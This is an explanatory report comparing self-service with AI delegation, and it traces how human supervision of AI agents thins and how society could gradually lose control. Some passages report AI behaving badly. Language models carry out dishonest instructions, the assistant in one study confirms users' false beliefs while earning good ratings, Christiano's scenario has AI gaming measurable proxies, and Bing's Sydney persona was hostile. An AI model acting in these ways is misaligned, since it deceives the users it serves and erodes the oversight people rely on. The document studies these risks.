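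Market share is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many cars the company has. The data company YipitData estimated that Waymo had 27% of San Francisco's market, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). A presentation by the investment firm Bond shows that the estimate covered the "San Francisco Operating Zone". In August 2026, YipitData put robotaxis at 15% of the value of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026). The two San Francisco figures may cover different areas, so they don't show that the share fell. Elsewhere, human drivers still provide nearly all rides, and The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* puts robotaxis at under 0.5% of Uber's trips.

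It isn't clear that robotaxi rides mostly replace rides with drivers. YipitData (2026) followed 268 established Uber customers who took up Waymo and 9,493 in the same markets who never rode it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups. Among those who took up Waymo, average total rides per person rose by 11%, from 22.8 to 25.3 per half-year. Many of their robotaxi trips may have been additional, much as online banking customers kept visiting their branch. A company can still lose market share when the market grows without it. The sample is small, though, and consists of unusually heavy users.

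Passengers lose some conveniences when there is no driver. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one participant pointed out that a human driver will usually stop for a bottle of water or to pick up a friend if asked. The researchers' own first rides sometimes cost only a few yuan, but later fares approached twice the price of an ordinary ride. Someone who gets used to robotaxis during a promotion has chosen them freely, but at a price that won't last.

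### Customer service

When asked about AI customer service in general, 64% of the 5,728 customers in a Gartner survey published in 2024 said they would prefer companies not to use it. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person, which is an objection to being forced to use AI more than to the AI itself.

Behaviour can be just as negative when people lose nothing by refusing. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned about 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. The chatbot sold as well as the proficient workers if nobody told customers it was a chatbot. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. But these customers could hang up and lose nothing, unlike a customer who needs help with a blocked card.

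Debt collection is closer to that case, because the borrower still owes the money after hanging up. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers were less effective than human ones. This shows that people respond differently to an AI, but it doesn't show that they would avoid one if they could.

High chatbot usage does not necessarily contradict the Gartner survey. Klarna said that its chatbot handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month in 2024, but customers reached the chatbot first, so the figure mostly reflects how Klarna had arranged its service. Even customers with a free choice might use a chatbot only to avoid a long wait for a person, and still wish the company didn't have a chatbot.

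In a fair test, callers would choose between a chatbot and a person with the same wait and the same ability to solve their problem. Companies have little reason to run one, since they introduced the chatbot to avoid paying for staff. Without such a test, the evidence on customer service is much weaker than the evidence on interviews or robotaxis.

### Trust in algorithms

Researchers studied this choice long before chatbots, usually with statistical models that made forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people forecasting tasks, such as using admissions data to predict how well business students would do. Some people first saw how accurate a model's forecasts were. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also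 seen it beat the human.

This reaction looks harsher than the one to self-service breakdowns, which customers forgave more readily than bad design. The type of error may explain the difference. A jammed cash machine has stopped working as intended, but a forecasting model makes errors even when it is working normally, so people expect it to make more. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants were more lenient with humans, who made bigger errors.

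A few years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph, then could revise their answers after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, people moved about 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards the human advice. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

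The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing it with strangers. Participants in the earlier study had seen the model make errors and often had to choose between it and themselves.

Some of the clearest resistance to AI was in medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when they expected a doctor to do it, and about 27% when they expected a computer. They traced the difference to a belief that a computer would overlook what was unusual about the patient. The resistance faded if the computer tailored its care to the individual or only advised a doctor who made the decision. The finding about advising doctors fits the hiring evidence, in which people were more willing to deal with an AI when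 a human had the final say.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer a human. Much of the older aversion to AI should therefore fade as AI improves, at least for jobs such as spotting fraud, but it could survive where people want someone to treat them as individuals.

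People may still prefer a person in emotional matters however good AI becomes. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people replies written by current language models but labelled some of them as human. People rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic and supportive, and quality can't explain the difference because AI wrote them all. People also consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

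### Keeping a decision or passing it on

For the applicants in the Philippines and the passengers in San Francisco, the AI took the place of another person who would have asked the questions or driven the car, so they did not give up a decision they would otherwise have made. People may resist letting an AI make their own decisions, even when they would benefit from it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this resistance in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Each participant could choose a risky project and how much to spend on making it succeed, or let a partner decide both. Participants stated the least the partner would have to spend before they would hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive. Bartling, Fehr and Herz then turned the two options into plain lotteries, with the same chances and payouts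 but no decision attached, and asked participants to value each one.

Someone who cared only about money would value the two lotteries equally. On average, people valued the one that matched handing over the decision about 17% more, which means they had demanded a better gamble in return for giving up control. If keeping a decision is worth $10 to someone in money terms, handing it over would have to be worth about $11.70 before she agreed. An AI that improved the result by 10% wouldn't persuade her, but one that improved it by 20% would.

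The partner in that experiment was a person with interests of their own, so the figure may not carry over to AI. A related experiment suggests that people also want to keep some control when they delegate to a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its answers, even by a small amount. Companies could make delegation more attractive by allowing small adjustments that give users little real influence.

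Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to hand over more and more decisions as AI improves, until deciding for themselves only leads to worse results. He also argues that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. The experiment supports his prediction in one respect, because people put a finite and fairly low price on control. It can't show whether they were right to accept that price. Also, no one in the laboratory had to consider giving up thousands of decisions at once, which is the case that worries Krook.

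People may pay to get rid of decisions that are unpleasant to make. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one player divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. The people who lost out could then punish either player. When the second player made the unfair choice, that player received most of the punishment, so delegating protected the first player. It is unclear whether delegating to an AI offers the same protection, because nobody can fine an AI, and people may direct their anger at whoever used it.

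An AI can also make it easier to be dishonest. In the *Nature* paper *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and between 12% and 16% when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A vague goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it.

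Nobody in that experiment faced punishment, so people were probably trying to protect their self-image more than to avoid blame. Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did. Still, most participants who had tried both said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do once they delegate than of why they choose to delegate.

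### The motives compared

Privacy is the only self-service motive that these choices don't test directly. The nearest evidence comes from *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), an experiment in which people discussed their health with an on-screen interviewer. Those who thought a computer was running the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things and showed their sadness more openly than those who thought a person was controlling it. Similarly, the Swedish shoppers bought more hard-to-pronounce drinks once they no longer had to ask a clerk, but neither group had chosen to avoid dealing with a person.

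| Motive | Self-service evidence | AI evidence | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Customers mention it most, and crowding moves people to machines | Applicants could have an AI interview sooner, but Waymo users often accepted a longer wait | Partly |
| Privacy | People buy more awkward items when they needn't ask | People disclose more to an interviewer they think is automated | Yes, but evidence on choice is missing |
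| Control | People like doing the job themselves | People demand compensation for giving up decisions | Yes, but here it discourages delegation |
| Price | A discount attracts some users | Many passengers paid more for a robotaxi | Not so far, and no study isolates price |
| Contact | Some people seek it and others avoid it | 22% chose a human interviewer, and people prefer humans for emotional support | Yes |
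| Blame | Little evidence | People cheat more through a machine, but evidence that they delegate to avoid blame is missing | Nothing to compare |

Self-service is most likely to mislead us about AI delegation when it comes to control, because the desire for control that helped self-checkout spread could slow the spread of AI agents, especially for decisions people now make themselves.

Waymo's early customers paid a premium, so they fairly clearly wanted the ride itself. Axios notes that robotaxis could eventually become the cheapest option because they need less labour. If that happens, passengers who would rather have a driver will also start using them to save money, and a rising market share will no longer show that people prefer the machine.

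## How supervision thins after people delegate

When a machine takes over a job, somebody usually still has to supervise the machine. At self-checkout, one attendant looks after a group of machines, clears error messages, checks the ages of customers buying alcohol and watches for theft. The attendant replaces several cashiers but does little of their old work.

Suppose one attendant supervises eight machines that each serve 30 customers an hour. That is 240 customers an hour, which leaves the attendant 3,600 ÷ 240 = 15 seconds for each. A cashier serving 30 customers an hour has two minutes for each.

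The 15 seconds per customer aren't spread evenly either. If one in ten of the 240 customers needs a minute of help, those 24 take up 24 minutes of the hour, leaving 10 seconds for each of the others. If one in five needs help, the others get less than 4 seconds each. A busy attendant will probably neglect watching for theft first, because thieves don't call for attention the way customers with frozen screens do.

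Self-checkout handled 29% of transactions at American food retailers in 2020, up from 23% a year earlier, according to the trade association FMI. The best-known loss figures come from the criminologist Adrian Beck, whose 2018 study, *Self-Checkout in Retail: Measuring the Loss*, estimated that a shop with 55% to 60% of its transactions going through self-checkout could expect losses about 31% higher. In his 2022 *Global Study on Self-Checkout*, retailers estimated that self-checkout caused as much as 23% of their unexplained losses. That share would be unremarkable if self-checkout also handled about 23% of their sales. Both figures include honest mistakes, some of which would happen even with an attendant at every machine.

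A shop may be right to accept such losses. If theft and mistakes normally cost it $1,000 a week, a 31% increase adds $310, which would pay a cashier for only about 20 hours at $15 an hour.

### When a check is worth making

The same reasoning applies to checking an AI's work. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *L* is the cost of letting the error through and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an AI agent's hotel booking, which costs $0.60 at the earlier rate of $0.30 a minute, and a wrong booking costs $20. If 5% of bookings are wrong, a check saves $1.00 on average and is worth making. If only 1% are wrong, it saves $0.20 and isn't.

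Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. It is sensible to stop checking because the error rate has fallen to 1%, but complacent to stop while it is still 5%, so a count of checks can't show whether someone is complacent. The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes, so an error that costs $2,000 justifies a two-minute check even if it happens only once in a thousand bookings.

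Complacency is most likely when people have other things to do. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people busy with other tasks missed more failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem didn't appear when watching the monitor was their only task. Self-checkout attendants and most employees who use AI have many other tasks.

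Oversight requires skill and authority as well as attention. A person who looks carefully may no longer have the skill to recognise an error, or may recognise it but lack the authority to stop the machine. A second attendant would give customers more attention, but hiring more supervisors wouldn't help if none of them could judge or reject the work.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest study of how people supervise AI agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its best evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in more than 40%.

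Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic argues that people move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to correct it. Approving each step is also tedious. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, reading each one may be a poor use of attention.

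Less reassuringly, experienced users may have become complacent and interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in only 32%. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. They may also have given it harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how carefully anyone is watching.

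The comparison included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users, who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have favoured automatic approval even as beginners.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many errors users missed. A user who catches 3 serious mistakes in 100 turns is supervising the agent fairly well if it made 4, but not if it made 10, though her interruption rate could be the same in both cases. The best evidence for the favourable reading comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and these users work for the company that makes it.

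Part of the supervision now depends on the agent asking for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A self-checkout machine similarly flashes a light for the attendant. This saves attention, but it works only for problems the system detects, and an agent that has confidently misunderstood an instruction has no reason to ask.

Among businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people also supervised agents less on harder tasks. People were at least somewhat involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement when there was none. A task with hundreds of steps is hard to approve one step at a time, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean people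 cared less.

### Who answers for the mistake

The rule for when to check depends on the person checking also bearing the consequences of any error, and employees often don't. A customer service worker who sends out a wrong answer written by AI may lose the company a customer but lose nothing herself, so the two minutes she saves by not checking may matter more to her than the mistake.

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, studied this problem in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, people played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written social media posts, two of which contained errors. One said a shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order, though the instructions said otherwise. Some participants were told to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that a basic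 check was enough and the posts could go straight to the client.

People who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the two false posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting them by about 75% for one post and 60% for the other. Complacency made no clear difference to whether people accepted the two correct posts, so complacent people weren't approving everything more readily.

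In a second experiment, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback. The summary contained invented praise for a clothing brand's colour options. Complacency again made people more likely to accept the error, and years of retail experience had no detectable effect on how complacent they were.

The later experiments suggest when the problem is worst. In a customer refund task, feeling unaccountable clearly increased complacency only when people had both complicated instructions and several other urgent jobs. In a clinic scheduling task, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's work if they were part of a team, perhaps because they expected somebody else to catch any errors. In a warranty claim task, complacency made people more prone to error when the company judged them on following procedure, but had no clear effect when it judged them on the result. Requiring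 employees to tick a box saying they have checked the AI's work may therefore achieve little.

These experiments help more with explaining why people neglect to check than with measuring how much they do. The scenarios were imaginary and brief, so they can't show whether people check less after months of working with AI. The analysis also appears to use how accountable people felt rather than which instructions they received. Conscientious people might feel more accountable and check more carefully whatever a manager says, which would make changing the instructions look more effective than it is.

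### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real work over a longer period. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

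| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, though AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. In the main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, using AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase.

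The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviews, because the company's total pull requests also rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them had none, roughly nine times as many.

Judging by the same figures, reviewers seem to have been mainly overwhelmed rather than complacent. The number of pull requests they commented on rose, from about 39 of the original 100 to 65 of the later 310. But the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. The records can't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading or a quick glance.

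Reviewers also don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than other code. Once He and colleagues accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change, pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. Review thinned for all the code, probably because it was all waiting in the same queue.

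So far, the drop in human review doesn't seem to have caused an obvious fall in quality at the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, less human review could be a reasonable saving. But these measures would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

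The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found a less uniform decline. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%.

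### Skill without the machine

Reviewers can quickly start reading more code if their employer gives them time, but restoring a lost skill takes longer. People may not notice they have lost it until the machine is switched off.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after getting used to it.

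In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes and other differences between patients could also matter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor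 of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) per examination barely changed.

Even if the whole decline was real, using AI could still be better for patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gains 8.1 points with AI and loses 6.0 without it, its overall detection rate rises if it uses AI in more than 6.0 ÷ (8.1 + 6.0) = 43% of examinations. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different studies. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before the clinic adopted it.

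A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
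| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change in either group from before they had AI to after. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but they hadn't clearly learned anything from it.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help. Perhaps the Polish doctors still knew what an adenoma looked like but had got used to waiting for the machine to mark it. That would be more a loss of attention than of skill, and should be easier to reverse.

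But there are less reassuring explanations. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also counted only larger polyps, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Some of the less experienced Norwegians also did very few examinations after AI was removed. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and a few months of AI use can't show what would happen to a doctor who had trained with it from the beginning.

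Losing a skill matters for oversight only if people need that skill to judge the machine's work. Drivers who can no longer read a paper map can still tell whether they have arrived. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, even if she would struggle to write it. But checking a medical diagnosis or a legal argument often takes the same expertise as producing it, so someone who has lost that expertise may not be able to supervise the AI that replaced it.

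### Decisions about one's own life

A person who asks an AI whether to leave her husband has no colleague to review the answer. She has to check it herself, using the same judgement she may be handing over to the AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Asking for advice or losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless it leads to one of these results.

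The study mainly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects, because a conversation rarely reveals a person's real values. Its three forms correspond to the three parts of the definition. An AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is spying on her, judge whether she is a good person, or write the messages she uses to end a relationship.

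Severe cases were rare. The most common form, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

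The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages the AI had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because somebody who regrets a message may never tell the AI.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when a user showed signs of having acted against her own values, but they stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally make this problem worse.

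The risky conversations also became more common among those users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It isn't clear that people were handing over more of their judgement, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations rather than following the same people over time. They also used AI to classify the conversations, and its labels were usually close to human ones but not exact. The study is good evidence that some people willingly surrender their judgement and enjoy it, but weak evidence that using AI gradually makes them do so.

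### The power to stop the machine

Attention and skill do little good if the person supervising a machine can't stop it. A self-checkout attendant who sees a problem can normally pause the sale, and a developer who reviews a change before it takes effect can refuse it. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. These changes no longer needed a person's consent, though a developer could still find a mistake afterwards and undo it.

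An agent's speed can take away a user's control even when nobody changes the rules. Most Claude Code turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. A user who steps away during a long turn may still have the right to stop the agent but return to find that it has already finished.

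How much thinner supervision matters depends on whether the person can undo what the agent did. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models, or about 8,000 in the study's sample of roughly a million. About 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. Some businesses may also have had checks that Anthropic couldn't see.

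Authority can be the easiest or the hardest of the three to recover, depending on who gave it up. A developer who turned on automatic approval can turn it off in seconds. An employee whose company has stopped asking for her approval has to persuade a manager to restore that step, and the manager may have already planned next year's staffing without it.

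## From many free choices to a collective loss of control

People could lose control of matters much larger than their own work without anyone deciding that they should. If enough people delegate to AI, the results affect everyone, including those who delegated nothing.

### Twenty-one reasonable choices

Suppose 21 people, firms or governments are each deciding whether to delegate a task to AI. An actor that delegates gains 10 and makes each of the other 20 lose 1. If *k* of the others have delegated, an actor ends up with 10 − *k* by delegating and −*k* by not delegating. Delegating is better by 10 whatever the others do, so all 21 do it. Each gains 10 and loses 20, so they all end up at −10, when they would have been at 0 if nobody had delegated.

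| Number who delegate | Result for each delegator | Result for each non-delegator | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | −1 | −10 |
| 5 | +6 | −5 | −50 |
| 10 | +1 | −10 | −100 |
| 12 | −1 | −12 | −120 |
| 21 | −10 | – | −210 |

After the first ten people delegate, each of them is still 1 better off than at the start, but the group as a whole has lost 100. Once delegators are losing too, none of them can improve her position by stopping on her own. If all 21 have delegated and one stops, she gives up her 10 and falls from −10 to −20.

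Economists call this a collective action problem. A binding agreement would solve it, since everyone prefers 0 to −10. Better information wouldn't, because all 21 could understand the table perfectly and still delegate.

Real delegation has this structure only if the total harm to other people exceeds the delegator's gain, and no rule or payment makes her take that harm into account. In the example, the harm to each of the others has to be more than 0.5. At 0.4, everyone would end up 2 units better off. In a country with a million other people, the threshold for the same gain of 10 is only one hundred-thousandth of a unit each. A harm that small would be hard to notice or measure, so people could easily overlook it or imagine it where there is none.

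Much delegation doesn't fit this pattern. Someone who lets an agent plan her holiday bears most of the consequences herself, including most of the loss if she forgets how to plan one. Some delegation helps other people. If each actor's delegation gave each of the other 20 a benefit of 1 instead of a cost, everyone would end at 30.

Competition between firms is harder to classify. A shop that cuts its costs with AI takes sales from its rivals, which looks like the example. But much of what the rivals lose goes to customers, who pay less and aren't among the 21. When Dutch petrol stations went unstaffed, for instance, drivers got some of the savings.

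Other cases fit better. In the tipping-point model of staffing, each customer who leaves raises the charge for those who stay. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the same reviewers handled all proposed changes, so one developer's extra output left less attention for everybody else's code. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among AI developers, where a company that slows down to work on safety bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to society.

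### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a whole society could lose control by delegating. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and spend money. They think this need is easy to underestimate because it has existed in every society so far. AI could reduce it, which would also make deliberate steering less effective. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers.

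In the American economy, pay for labour made up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues use. A person can buy coffee because someone needs her work and pays for it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others, but AI might be able to do those too. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would then lose business to firms that didn't, and there would be less reason to train people for work that AI was about to take over. People might not be able to see this coming from wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI can do everything.

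Governments also depend on their citizens' work. In an invented example, a government gets 85% of its revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. A policy that shrinks those by 10% costs it 8.5% of its revenue, so it has a good reason to avoid the policy. If AI companies' profits later supply most of the revenue and ordinary people supply only 15%, the same policy costs 1.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

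A government also needs people to enforce its orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats them risks a coup. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce that risk and make it easier to stop protests before they grow.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AI writes, recommends and reads much of what a society produces, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues' example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar character after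 a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the example shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

These changes could still be manageable if one institution could make up for another's failings. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Weaker laws would let them replace more people and earn more, so a loss in one area makes losses in the others harder to reverse.

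Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI or a person to seize power, and both could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

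That last point separates the argument from its best-known forerunner, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that has failed to make AI pursue what people intend. Christiano worried that AI would get very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and less good at the real goal of preventing crime. Police could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. He expected people to get richer for a while, and countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. There might be no single moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

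Both are arguments about incentives, supported by history, and neither measures how far the process has gone. The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't settle the matter. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also point out that people who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent disempowerment would have to show both that delegation erodes people's influence and that they then lose every realistic way to restore it.

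### Did anyone consent?

People can have grounds for complaint even if everyone delegated willingly. Each of the 21 actors agreed only to her own delegation, which gained her 10. She lost 20 because of other people's decisions, which nobody asked her about.

Even her consent to her own part normally requires that she know what she is agreeing to, have a real alternative, and be able to withdraw.

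The first condition is difficult to meet. A shopper at a self-checkout can see the queue, but she doesn't know whether the shop will close its staffed tills next year, and the shop may not know either. A person who starts using an AI assistant knows even less, because the wider effects depend on millions of other users and on systems that don't exist yet. But requiring people to foresee all this would be too strict, just as it would have been too strict to expect car buyers in 1920 to predict the growth of the suburbs. It would be fairer to require firms to tell customers what the firms do know, such as that the telephone line will close once enough people use the chatbot.

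The second condition holds best at the beginning. The jobseekers in the Philippines could choose a human interviewer, and San Francisco's robotaxi passengers could call a driver instead. If the staffed option later shrinks, new users may not have that choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect some parts of culture to become inaccessible without AI, much as few people can deal with the courts without a lawyer. A child born after that point would never have the choice. Usage could therefore keep rising while the share of users who had consented fell.

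The ability to withdraw matters most, because it can partly make up for poor information. Someone who didn't foresee a bad result can leave when she discovers it. First Chicago's customers could refuse to pay the teller fee because other banks still had tellers.

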